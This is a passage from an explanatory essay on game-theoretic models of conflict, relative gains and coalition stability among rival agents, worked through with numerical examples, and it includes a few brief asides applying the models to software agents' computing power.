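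Each agent had 25 before the improvement, so Agent 1's absolute income has risen by two-thirds, but its share has fallen from a half to a third. An agent that cared only about its share would refuse the new technology. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, cites work by the economist Gonzalez in which agents turn down better technology even though it's free, because their own consumption would fall. Skaperdas also warns against treating the inverse link between productivity and power as universal, since it depends partly on how output is produced.

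If both agents became four times as productive, they would fight as much as before and each would get four times as much output. The same holds if their resources grow in proportion. The common-pool model is therefore scale invariant, but in its strong form the agents' relative resources don't affect the outcome either.

That changes if the prize comes from outside and doesn't grow with the agents. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, works through this case. With m = 1 and equally skilled fighters, each agent wants to spend a quarter of the prize's value. If the prize is worth 100 and the agents hold 15 and 5 units, neither has 25, so both spend everything and net 60 and 20 respectively. If their resources grow tenfold while the prize stays the same, each spends 25 and nets 25. The richer agent still starts with three times as much as its rival,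 but it no longer has an advantage in the contest because its rival has enough to match its spending.

### Ten agents in the common pool

With n equal agents that hold R units each, an extra unit of fighting still costs an agent only its share of the lost output, which is now 1/n of a unit. Setting this cost equal to the gain gives the proportion of resources that all the agents spend on fighting:

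G / R = m(n − 1) / (m(n − 1) + 1)

With ten agents and m = 1, each agent spends 9/10 of its resources on fighting. If each starts with 10 units, it ends up with 1. With only two agents, each would end up with 5.

The strong form of the paradox also fails more easily when there are many agents. With m = 1, an agent needs at least (n − 1) / n of the average holding to fight as hard as everyone else. This threshold is half the average for two agents and nine-tenths for ten. In the earlier unequal group, A holds 20 units, B holds 16 and the other eight hold 8 each. The average is 10, so the eight small agents fall short of the 9 units they would each need. They put everything they have into fighting, while A and B put in about 11.4 units each.

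Total output is only 13.2 units. Despite A's lead over B, they get 1.73 each, while the others get 1.21 each. A's advantage over the small agents shrinks from 2.5 times to 1.4 times. Relative resources still matter a little, but all ten agents are much poorer than they would be if property were secure.

### What a newcomer adds

*Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares this model with Tullock's. A newcomer does less harm to the others in the production model because it brings resources, whereas in Tullock's contest it only adds another claimant to a fixed prize. With m = 1 and n agents, each agent's income is proportional to 1/n in the production model and 1/n² in Tullock's contest. Going from two agents to ten cuts each agent's income to a fifth in the production model and to a twenty-fifth in Tullock's.

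Hausken describes the newcomer as enlarging the pie. It certainly adds to what the agents could produce, but what they actually produce is nR / (1 + m(n − 1)), and whether that rises depends on decisiveness. If each agent brings 10 units, the totals are:

| Agents | Output, m = 0.5 | Output, m = 1 | Output, m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 10 | 5.3 |
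| 100 | 19.8 | 10 | 5.0 |

With m = 1, a hundred agents produce no more than one agent would alone, because each newcomer causes as much extra fighting as it brings in resources. If m is higher, newcomers reduce total output. Even when m is 0.5, a hundred agents with a thousand units of resources between them produce just under 20.

Hausken also divided the agents into groups whose members fight other groups together and then fight one another for the group's share. When two groups of ten compete for a fixed prize, members put 180 times as much effort into fighting one another as into fighting the other group, because each leaves the outside fight to the rest of its group. In the production model, members put almost equal effort into the two kinds of fighting.

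Joining a group therefore doesn't guarantee an agent a higher income. Suppose ten agents with 10 units each form two groups of five, and decisiveness is 1 both within and between groups. In Hausken's solution each agent gets 0.56 units, less than the 1 unit it would get if all ten fought separately. His method in effect has the groups fight each other first. Members put a lot into that fight because much of whatever they held back would go into fighting one another. If they chose their effort for both fights at once, each would get 1 unit, the same as without groups. If members shared equally and didn't fight among themselves, each would get 5 units.

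### Peace when everyone shares the cost of arming

Complete peace is impossible in the ratio form but possible in the difference form, as in the contest for a fixed prize. Caruso describes an earlier model by Skaperdas in which agents may all choose not to arm if weapons are ineffective enough and the agents are similarly productive.

Suppose n equal agents are at peace and their total output is T. The first unit of arms raises an agent's share by k × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n), but the agent loses 1/n of a unit of output. An agent therefore gains nothing by arming if kT is at most n / (n − 1). If the first unit brings no net gain, larger efforts can't either, so they don't need a separate check as they do in the contest for a fixed prize.

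With k = 0.04, two agents can keep the peace if their total output is no more than 50, but ten can do so only up to about 28. In the contest for a fixed prize, the limit rose from 100 to about 127 as the number of agents went from two to ten. The limits move in opposite directions because the two models divide the losses from arming differently. An agent that arms to win a fixed prize bears the whole loss, while one that arms by taking resources out of common production passes most of the loss on to the others, and its own share shrinks as the number of agents grows.

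Absolute scale also matters. Ten agents with 2 units each can live in peace because their total output is 20. If each has 10 units, they arm, even though their relative power is the same.

### Fighting over resources instead of output

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when anarchy can last. In his model, agents fight over resources, such as land, instead of output. Each agent keeps whatever it produces with the resources it controls, so there is no common pool of output. An agent can also use the resources it wins to keep fighting, so an advantage in one round can grow in the next.

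Suppose two agents start with 60 and 40 of 100 units of land, and both always put the same proportion of their resources into fighting. The ratio form redivides all the land each round, so the new ratio between their holdings is the old ratio raised to the power m.

| Round | First agent's land, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 60 | 69.2 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 60 | 83.5 |
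| 3 | 51.3 | 60 | 96.2 |

The balance is stable only if m is less than 1. An early lead then shrinks, because doubling the fighting less than doubles the ratio of success. If m is greater than 1, a small lead grows until one agent has almost everything. If m equals 1, a lead persists when the two agents fight equally hard, and even a slight difference in how hard they fight makes it grow.

Values of m just below 1 can still produce very unequal outcomes. If one agent keeps putting a larger proportion of its resources into fighting than the other, the ratio of their land holdings settles at the ratio of those proportions raised to the power m / (1 − m). When m = 0.5, an agent that puts in twice the proportion ends up with twice as much land. When m = 0.9, it ends up with 2⁹, or 512, times as much.

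If n equal agents fighting over land each choose a lasting proportion to spend on fighting, the equilibrium proportion is m(n − 1) / (n − m). For ten agents with m = 0.5, this is 47 percent, compared with 82 percent in the common-pool model. As the number of agents grows, the proportion approaches 50 percent in the fight over land but 100 percent in the common-pool model. The proportions differ because an agent fighting over land keeps its own output, so it bears the whole loss when it produces less.

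### The minimum income for survival

Hirshleifer's second condition is that every agent's income must exceed a viability minimum, the amount it needs to survive. For a software agent, this might be the computing power it needs to keep running. With equal agents and a fixed total of resources, each agent's income in the model is

(1 − m) × total resources / (n − m)

If ten agents have 100 units between them and the decisiveness of fighting, m, is 0.5, each gets about 5.3. If an agent needs 6 to survive, the ten can't all survive, even though m is low enough for a stable balance. Eight agents could survive on the same total, because each would get 6.7. If m rose to 0.9, ten agents would get only 1.1 each, so greater decisiveness can leave agents with too little to survive before it makes the balance unstable.

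The condition on m doesn't depend on total resources, but the survival minimum is a fixed amount. If total resources grow a thousandfold and each agent still needs 6 units, 8,333 agents can survive instead of eight. A balance that failed because everyone was poor could then last, even though relative power hadn't changed.

Hirshleifer described two ways anarchy can break down. It can give way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to "amorphy", in which agents stop holding resources and consume what they find. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009), a later version of the article published as a book chapter, gives the example of fish in the open sea, which don't defend territories because their food is too hard to hold on to. Anarchy can therefore end without the strongest agent taking over.

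### Bargaining and destruction

The agents in the common-pool model never negotiate, and their fights use up only the effort put into them. Real wars destroy a great deal, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas therefore add a stage in which the agents arm and then either agree on a division or fight.

Suppose m = 1, two agents have 100 units between them, and a war would destroy 40 percent of their output. The agents can start with 50 units each or with 75 and 25.

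| | Each spends on arms | Output after any war | Each gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Settlement in proportion to chances of winning | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Settlement that splits the savings from peace equally | 18.75 | 62.5 | 31.25 |

If agents divide output in proportion to their chances of winning a war, they save what the war would have destroyed. But they don't arm any less, because an extra weapon improves an agent's bargaining position as much as it would have improved its odds in battle. The paradox of power still holds too, since the agents with 75 and 25 units still get equal incomes. So the simpler model, without bargaining, accurately describes this kind of armed peace.

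Agents spend less on arms if each gets what it could expect from war plus an equal share of the output that war would have destroyed, because weapons don't affect the equal shares. The more destructive war is, the larger those shares are. If war destroyed 90 percent of output, each agent would spend only about 4.5 units on arms. This is one way for absolute power to matter, and it is related to deterrence. The effect is weaker with many agents. Ten equal agents using this rule would still spend 84 percent of their resources on arms if war destroyed 40 percent of output, compared with 90 percent without the rule.

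Agents that dislike risk have a further reason to settle, because they prefer a certain 25 units to an even chance of 50 or nothing. Dividing resources by agreement can also avoid waste, such as a victor holding more land than its people can farm.

Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, found a case where the argument for settlement fails. In their baseline model with two equal sides, guarding a settlement takes more arms than fighting does, so fighting can be the better choice, although total peace would be better than either. One reason is that an agent that expects to use its weapons has to count the damage to the prize, while one that only bargains with them doesn't.

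War can also be the better choice because the winner's advantage lasts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that agents who care enough about the future may fight even when they understand the situation perfectly and a settlement would be better in the short run. Suppose the winner of a war between the two agents above permanently gains all 100 units of resources and no longer needs to arm. A settlement in proportion to their chances of winning gives each agent 25 now and in each later period. War gives each an expected 15 now and an even chance of getting 100 in every later period, or 50 per period on average. An agent that isn't averse to risk prefers war if it values the whole future at more than 0.4 times as much as the present.

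With ten equal agents, that threshold falls to about 0.04. Arming uses up so much that each agent gets only 1 unit per period from a settlement, so it gives up very little by fighting for a one-in-ten chance of 100. The calculation assumes a single war among all ten, with one winner that nobody can challenge afterwards. Under those assumptions, an armed peace becomes less stable as the number of agents grows.

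## Whether more rivals make relative gains matter less (1988 to 2003)

In the common-pool model, an agent that cared only about its share would refuse a technology that made it richer. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states turn down treaties and trade deals for the same reason. An agent's relative gain from a deal is what it gains minus what its rivals gain. Realists expect states to refuse a profitable deal if a rival would profit more from it. Liberal institutionalists expect states to care mainly about their own profit and think international institutions can help them cooperate.

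### Grieco's argument for refusing

Grieco made the best-known version of the realist claim in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that liberal institutionalists had misunderstood anarchy. In Grieco's view, states without a common authority have to distrust one another, and their security ultimately depends on their relative capabilities. Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists". They care more about not falling behind than about getting ahead, and they will give up large absolute gains to stop a partner from getting ahead of them.

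He also offered a formula for a state's utility:

own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

Here k is the state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, and Grieco took k to be above zero even between allies. If a deal gives A 3 units and B 5, A's utility is 3 − 2k, so A refuses if k is more than 1.5.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula predicts refusal less often than Grieco's description of it implies. Suppose a deal gives one state 25 units and its partner 60. According to that description, the first state should refuse because its partner gains more. But if k, the state's sensitivity to the gap, is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it accepts. The formula predicts refusal only when the gap is large enough or the state is sensitive enough.

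Lieshout also objected that Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal. A state will join an alliance if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it, even if its ally gains far more. A state that is better off with things as they are will refuse a deal, even if it would gain more than its partner.

### Why outsiders change the answer

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two agents, but argued that they matter much less when there are more. The reason is easiest to see in a simple formula. Suppose an agent puts a weight of w on its relative gain and 1 − w on its absolute gain:

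payoff = (1 − w) × own gain + w × (own gain − rivals' average gain)

Suppose A puts a weight of 0.8 on relative gains in the deal that gives A 3 units and B 5. With two agents, A's payoff is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (3 − 5), or −1, so it refuses. With ten equal agents, the other eight get nothing from the deal. A's nine rivals therefore gain 5/9 of a unit on average, and A's payoff is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (3 − 0.56), or about 2.6. A now accepts, because the deal puts it 2 units behind B but 3 units ahead of each of the other eight agents.

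| Agents | A's payoff from the deal | Most that B can gain before A refuses 3 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 33.75 |
| 100 | 2.96 | 371.25 |

Adding a third agent is enough to change A's answer. A weight of 0.8 is also a strong concern for relative gains by Grieco's standard, since with two agents it leads to the same choices as a k of 4.

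The effect holds even for agents that care only about relative gains. Two such agents are in a constant-sum game, so they can never both profit from a deal. With three agents, each will accept a deal in which its partner gains up to twice as much as it does, and with ten, up to nine times as much.

Having more agents can also change the kind of game they play. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The raiding game between C and D was a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal found that concern for relative gains gives a good reason to treat relations between two states as a prisoner's dilemma, but that this concern matters much less if the game wasn't already one.

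Suppose two agents can work together and get 4 units each. An agent that backs out alone gets 3 and leaves its partner with nothing, and if both back out, each gets 2. An agent whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If there are only two agents, backing out becomes the better choice whatever the partner does only if the weight on relative gains is above 0.25. With three agents the weight has to be above 0.5, and with five or more, no weight up to 1 is enough.

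If the game is already a prisoner's dilemma, any concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, uses a version in which each agent loses 1 unit if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 10.

Suppose the agents play this game repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good once the other defects. If they care only about absolute gains, they can keep cooperating as long as they value each round at least 0.2 times as much as the one before. If they put a weight of 0.8 on relative gains, that minimum rises to 0.91 for two agents alone, but only to 0.33 for a pair among ten.

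### Deals that leave nobody out

The number of agents matters in these examples only because most of them aren't part of the deal. If all ten agents join, and A gains 3 units while each of the others gains 5, A's rivals gain 5 on average. A's payoff is −1 again, so it refuses, as it did when B was its only rival and as it would if a hundred agents joined on the same terms.

A deal between two agents also makes the others worse off by their own measure. When A and B gain 3 and 5, each of the eight outsiders has a payoff of about −0.7, which gives them a reason to make deals of their own. Suppose all ten pair off on the same terms. A's rivals now gain 4.1 units on average, and A's payoff is about −0.3, slightly worse than if nobody had made a deal. But if A pulled out while the other four pairs went ahead, its payoff would be about −2.8. So A would prefer that nobody made such deals, but it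 does better by making one, whatever the others do. Having more rivals makes A more willing to cooperate, even though A may end up less satisfied.

Fear of being left out can also speed up negotiations. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, the French and German leaders raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own. Such a threat is possible only with three or more parties.

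Public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed, are harder to fit into Snidal's argument. According to a research proposal listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Snidal's model covers only two cooperating actors, and his conclusions are wrong for public goods among many. The proposal gives no proof, but a simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose A can spend 2 units to build a defence against pathogens that is worth 5 units to every agent, including A. A gains 3 and each of the others gains 5, so with a weight of 0.8 on relative gains, A's payoff is −1, however many agents there are. A would build the defence only if it were worth more than 10 units to each agent. If A cared only about absolute gains, it would build the defence if it were worth more than 2.

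A treaty can solve this problem if every agent contributes on the same terms. If each of the ten agents spends 2 units and each contribution is worth 5 units to every agent, each gains a net 48 units and none falls behind. Even with a weight of 0.8 on relative gains, each has a payoff of 9.6. The agents still have to make sure that everyone contributes, and Lieshout argued that cooperation is easier in groups small enough for members to notice when someone doesn't. So having more agents can make uneven deals between pairs more acceptable but a general treaty harder to enforce.

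### Which rivals an agent compares itself with

Averaging across rivals assumes that A worries about each of them equally, so in the example with ten agents, B accounts for a ninth of A's concern. If A regards B as its main threat, B may account for more. A refuses the deal if B's share is more than three-quarters.

A might also compare itself only with its strongest rival. Before the deal, each of the ten agents has 10 units. Afterwards A has 13, B has 15 and the others still have 10. A's share of the total has risen from 10 to 12 percent, but it now trails B by 2 units. If A measures relative gains by that gap, its payoff is −1, as with two agents. Snidal allowed for a similar case, saying relative gains may still influence who cooperates with whom if a few states matter much more than the rest.

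### Mosher's objection

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that this line of work depends on two inaccurate assumptions. One is that states compare gains in absolute units, when they compare percentage gains. The other is that new states are simply added to the system, when nowadays they come from the breakup of existing ones, such as the Soviet Union.

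Together, the two changes can remove the benefit of having more states. Suppose A and B have 10 units each, and the usual deal gives A 3 units and B 5, or gains of 30 and 50 percent. With a weight of 0.8 on relative gains, A's payoff in percentage points is 30 − 0.8 × 50, or −10, so it refuses. Now suppose B breaks up into nine equal states, which would split B's 5 units equally under the same deal. Each starts with 1.11 units and gains 0.56.

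| | Rivals' average gain | A's payoff | A's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rival, measured in units | 5 | −1 | Refuses |
| Nine rivals, measured in units | 0.56 | 2.6 | Accepts |
| One rival, measured in percent | 50% | −10 | Refuses |
| Nine rivals, measured in percent | 50% | −10 | Refuses |

The breakup changes A's mind if A counts units, because B's gain is now spread over nine states, but it makes no difference if A counts percentages. Neither measure is right in every case. If the nine successor states would still fight A together, the threat is unchanged and counting units understates it. If they are rivals of one another, A is probably safer, and counting percentages doesn't reflect that.

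Mosher found that relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions when the number of states increases, which qualifies Snidal's conclusion but does not reverse it. His model also predicts how breakups of states and mergers such as the European Union change the likelihood of cooperation.

The same problem arises when an AI agent splits into copies. If B divides its computing power among nine copies that work together, A has more rivals but no less reason to worry about their gains. If A judged the danger by the average gain per rival, B's split could mislead it.

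### Powell's argument about the cost of force

So far, we have treated concern for relative gains as part of what an agent wants. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell explained this concern without assuming it. In his model, states care only about their absolute wealth, but a state that gains less than its rival now may suffer an absolute loss later if the rival can use force against it.

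Suppose A and B have 10 units each. In the first stage, they decide whether to make the deal that gives A 3 units and B 5. In the second, either can attack. As in Lanchester's equations, the larger side always wins, and equal sides are equally likely to win. The winner takes everything that the war doesn't destroy.

A has to work backwards from the second stage to decide whether to accept the deal. Without the deal, neither side attacks, because an even chance of winning what war leaves of the 20 units is worth less than the 10 each already has. With the deal, A has 13 units and B has 15. If war destroys 40 percent of the total, B can attack and end up with 60 percent of 28, or 16.8 units. That is more than 15, so B attacks and A loses everything. A therefore refuses the deal, even though it cares only about its own wealth.

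If war destroys half of the total, B would end up with only 14 units, so it doesn't attack, and A can accept the deal and keep its 13 units. B attacks only if war would destroy less than about 46 percent of the total. The deal and each agent's goals are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much war destroys.

The result also depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. Under the ratio form with m = 4, B's chance of winning is about 0.64, and it attacks only if war destroys less than about 16 percent. With m = 1, B's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so it never gains by attacking, and A can ignore the difference between 13 and 15. A therefore has most to fear from B's larger gain when war destroys little and a small lead is decisive.

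Absolute scale also matters if the winner of a war loses a fixed amount, however large the two sides are. Suppose that loss is 14 units. If B attacked after the deal, it would end up with 28 − 14, or 14 units, compared with 15 at peace, so it doesn't attack. If all holdings and gains are a thousand times larger and the loss is still 14, B would end up with 27,986 units by attacking, compared with 15,000 at peace, so it attacks. A would therefore accept the original deal but refuse the larger one. If weapons instead become so destructive that any war ruins most of what the winner could take, relative gains matter less.

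Powell's argument also explains why the threat to stop cooperating may not be enough to deter defection. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish a defector in later rounds. But according to the 2024 essay on the debate, the game changes completely if one side can eliminate the other, because the victim won't be there for the next round.

B could remove the danger by giving up part of its gain. If A and B each gain 4 units, they have 14 each, neither attacks, and both are better off than without a deal. Concern about relative gains therefore blocks this deal only if B can't credibly promise not to attack and the two can't divide the gains evenly. Computing power is easy to divide, but if the gain is a new skill or discovery that helps B more, B may have to give A something else to make up the difference.

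Bargaining over the division can take a long time. In *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiations"), Ebina (2022) models governments that choose negotiators to bargain for them. However much the governments care about relative gains, repeated negotiations can reach an efficient outcome, one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. But governments that care a lot about relative gains make slow progress and have little incentive to keep renegotiating.

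### What the 1993 exchange settled

Grieco, Powell and Snidal, the three main writers in this debate, answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and he said this proof didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. Mosher reopened the question in 2003 with his own objections.

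Grieco rated Powell's model more highly but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He acknowledged the possibility of dividing gains more evenly, but replied that real states sometimes receive unequal gains. He thought it implausible to expect them to routinely solve the problem by bargaining. His observation about states is fair, but it doesn't explain when bargaining fails.

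By then few scholars disputed that relative gains could obstruct a deal between two states, or that outsiders could weaken the effect in at least some models. They had not agreed on how much real states care about relative gains, which rivals they compare themselves with, or how often they can divide gains evenly. Powell and Snidal both presented their work as building on parts of realism and of its liberal rival.

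The 2024 essay argues that evidence couldn't have settled the original dispute, because the two schools had assumed different preferences. It follows Powell in comparing states to firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market both want to maximise profit, and explain their different behaviour by their different situations. Similarly, a state's concern for relative gains could result from its security situation, including how easily others can attack it, and would then need explaining.

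The essay also argues from bargaining theory that all gains are relative, because a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. This holds for dividing the 8 units that A and B's deal creates, which is a constant-sum game. But those units exist only if A and B make the deal, so deciding whether to make it isn't a constant-sum game.

### Agents of comparable strength

On Grieco's view, comparable agents would often refuse uneven deals. Lieshout refined this view by arguing that states are less sensitive to gaps in payoffs when their capabilities differ, which makes refusal more likely among equals. If A has 100 units and B has 10, a deal that gives A 3 more and B 5 more leaves A far ahead. If both have 10, the same deal makes B stronger.

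Snidal's argument implies that ten such agents should instead accept many uneven deals in pairs or small groups, partly because each deal puts its members ahead of everyone else. Their willingness to do so makes cooperation easier but doesn't keep the agents equal. In some later models, large groups make equality less stable.

Powell's argument doesn't specify the number of agents and depends more on how much an attacker loses by fighting. Among ten agents, those losses include any that the bystanders might inflict. If B has 15 units and attacks A, which has 13, Lanchester's equations predict that B will win with about 7.5 units left. Unless B can quickly use what it captured, it is now weaker than each of the eight agents that stayed out, and any one of them could defeat it.

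## When agents can combine against the strongest (1989 to 2008)

If bystanders can join forces, even an agent at full strength has to consider who might combine against it, and being the strongest may make it the target.

### Who is needed and who isn't

In the basic model of the political scientists Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (*The Balance of Power*, 1989), states share a fixed total of resources, and any group with more than half of the total can take resources from the rest. They distinguished system stability, in which no state is at risk of losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. According to *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a later paper on simulating such systems, R. Harrison Wagner's 1986 work also focused on system stability.

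System stability requires every state to be essential. A state is essential if at least one group has a majority of resources with it but not without it. Suppose an agent has 2 units and its two rivals have 49 each. Neither rival has a majority, but either would have one with the small agent's help, so the small agent is essential. Suppose instead that it has three rivals, with 40, 30 and 28 units. Any two of them have a majority, and no group needs the small agent's 2 units to get past 50. The others can divide those units among themselves. The small agent has the same absolute power and the same 2 percent share in both cases, but it is safe only in the first.

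Essential agents survive because they can buy off an attacker. Suppose A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25, and B and C plan to attack A. B can't expect to end up with more than 50 units, because C won't help B gain a majority that B could then use against C. So A gives B 15 units, which brings B to 50 without a fight and leaves A and C with 25 each.

The new distribution also meets the condition for resource stability, which is that one state holds exactly half of all resources. A and C together can match B but can't overpower it. B could take more from A only if C stood aside, and C won't, because B would take from C next.

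Ten agents with 10 units each have system stability but not resource stability. A majority takes six agents, so each agent is essential to some group, which protects its existence. But any six can demand resources from the other four, so the agents may not keep their equal shares.

Both conditions depend only on shares, so they are scale invariant. The second is also very fragile. If B's 50 units grow by 1 percent while the others don't grow, B has a majority and can take everything. The full theory therefore includes economic growth and preventive war, as well as geography and the costs of fighting. The chapter *Resource stability and the balance of power* warns that unstable resources can lead to conflict in a system that otherwise protects every state's survival.

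Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, then modelled the states' moves one at a time, with nobody to enforce agreements. They found that a balance of power can still protect every state. They compared their model to the frictionless planes of physics, and claimed only that there is at least one world in which this happens.

### Partners who would turn on each other

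A's payment to B works because B receives the resources immediately. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies agents that can't hand over their power. A group with more than half of the power can eliminate everyone else, and the survivors share a prize in proportion to their power. Promises aren't binding, so some survivors can then eliminate others.

Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive even though none of them trusts the others.

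If a fourth agent with power 10 joins, the first three can eliminate it because they have 12 between them. They can do so safely because they already know that no two of them will attack the third. The fourth agent can't save itself by offering one of them an alliance. If it allied with the agent that has power 5, for example, the two would easily defeat the others, but the weaker partner would then be alone with an agent twice as strong.

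The three agents form what Acemoglu and colleagues call a self-enforcing coalition. No part of it can overpower the rest and then be safe from further betrayal. If several self-enforcing coalitions could win, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares. The fourth agent's fate therefore depends on its power in an unexpected way:

| Power of the fourth agent | Who survives |
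| --- | --- |
| 2 | The agents with 2, 3 and 4 |
| 4.5 | The agents with 3, 4 and 4.5 |
| 10 | The agents with 3, 4 and 5 |
| 12 | All four |
| 13 | Only the fourth agent |

With power 4.5, the fourth agent would get 39 percent of the prize, but with power 10 it gets nothing. At power 10, it would therefore gain by destroying more than half of its own power, if the others could see this and knew it couldn't rebuild. With power 12 it is safe because the other three together can only match it, and with 13 it can eliminate all of them.

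The weakest agent can keep the others safe. If the agent with power 3 drops out of the original group, the agent with 5 eliminates the one with 4. If the weakest agent instead grows to 4, neither of the two agents with power 4 can eliminate the other, so they can trust each other without a promise and they eliminate the agent with 5.

The same reasoning applies to ten equal agents. A group of two is safe because its members are evenly matched. A group of three isn't, because two members can eliminate the third and then be safe. A group of four is safe because an attack would require three members, who would then be unsafe themselves. Groups of five, six or seven aren't safe because four members could eliminate the rest, but a group of eight is. Eight of the ten agents can therefore eliminate the other two, and nothing determines which two.

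Small inequalities change this result. Suppose the ten agents have powers of 10.0, 10.1 and so on up to 10.9. A pair is no longer safe, because one partner is always slightly stronger. Groups of three are now safe, and the next larger safe size is seven. The seven weakest agents eliminate the three strongest, although the strongest agent is only 9 percent stronger than the weakest.

These results are scale invariant, but an agent's share or rank alone doesn't determine whether it survives. The agent with power 10 has 45 percent of the total and ranks first, but it is the only one of the four that doesn't survive.

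Niou and colleagues' theory leads to a different result for the same four agents. All four are essential, so all four survive. The agent with 10 units can survive by giving 6 to the agent with 5, which then becomes the strongest, with 11 of the 22 units, the most it could hope to hold after an attack. The first agent's survival therefore depends on whether it can transfer its power. An agent could transfer computing power, but perhaps not a skill.

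### The jungle, where only rank counts

Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) leaves out coalitions, and in its model being strong is always an advantage. The model starts from a commonly known ranking of agents by strength, whereas the standard economic model of a market starts from what each agent owns. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without any loss to itself. In equilibrium, no agent can improve its position by taking something from a weaker agent or something that nobody holds.

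Suppose ten agents compete for ten houses and each can use only one. The strongest takes its favourite, the second strongest takes its favourite of the remaining nine, and so on down to the weakest. This allocation is the only equilibrium, and it is efficient.

Only the agents' rank in power matters in this model, so agents with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 choose in the same order as agents with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 5.1. The agent with a power of 10 gets first choice of everything, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model the others eliminate it.

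The strongest agent doesn't take everything, because the model limits how much each agent can consume. Suppose there are 100 units of a single good and ten agents who can each use up to 30. The three strongest get 30 each, the fourth gets 10 and the other six get nothing. If the total grows to 300 units, every agent gets 30, whatever their rank. Absolute abundance can therefore make relative power irrelevant if agents' wants are limited. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that a desire for ever more wealth is realistic, but they see it as a desire for status or influence, which their model leaves out.

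Strength also doesn't guarantee wealth in the jungle. If the strongest agent's favourite house is the one everyone else likes least, some market prices make that agent the poorest. But when all agents have the same tastes and limits, and market prices exist that support the allocation, stronger agents are at least as wealthy as weaker ones. *The curse of wealth and power* (2004), an earlier note by the same two economists, presents another model in which more power doesn't necessarily bring more wealth.

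Piccione and Rubinstein planned to add coalitions to their model later, and remarked that the stability of coalitions seemed to be "a subtle issue". A ranking alone can't show whether the second and third strongest agents could together defeat the first, so the model would also need to specify how strengths combine.

### Pillage, where wealth is power

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) studies games in which loot makes an agent stronger, unlike in the jungle. Any group can rob a less powerful group, and the robbery always succeeds and uses up no wealth. In the best-known version, a group's power is its total wealth. Agents that neither gain nor lose from a robbery stay out of it.

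*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) shows that a distribution is completely safe from robbery only if one agent owns everything or two agents own half each. Otherwise, an agent with more than half can rob the rest, and the others can combine to rob any agent that has something but less than half.

Jordan therefore used a weaker test, the stable set, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had introduced. A set of distributions is stable if no robbery leads from one distribution in the set to another, and every distribution outside the set is open to a robbery that leads to one inside. When wealth is power, there is exactly one stable set, and in it each agent's share is either 0 or one of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

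With three agents, one stable distribution of wealth is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The richest agent could rob either of the others, but robbing one would give it three-quarters of all wealth, enough to rob the third agent too. If the third agent looks ahead, it helps the first victim, and their combined wealth matches the richest agent's. Equal thirds aren't stable, because two agents can rob the third and end up with a half each. That outcome is stable, so neither robber has to fear the other.

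Ten agents with 10 units each are also unstable. Six of them can take 3.75 units from each of the other four, leaving six agents with 12.5 units and four with 6.25. That distribution is stable because the shares are eighths and sixteenths. Alternatively, eight agents can take everything from the other two, leaving each of the eight with 12.5 units. Eight is also the number of equal agents that survive in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, for a similar reason.

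Which distributions are stable depends heavily on how the game treats bystanders. In an earlier game, from *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003), a coalition needs more than half of all wealth before it can take anything, so bystanders' wealth counts against it. The stable set contains every distribution in which one agent has exactly half, and equal divisions among two, four, eight or any other power of two. Holdings of 50, 30 and 20 are therefore stable, as they are for Niou and colleagues. They aren't stable in the 2006 game, because the agent with 30 can rob the agent with 20 while the richest stays out.

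### If strengths don't simply add up

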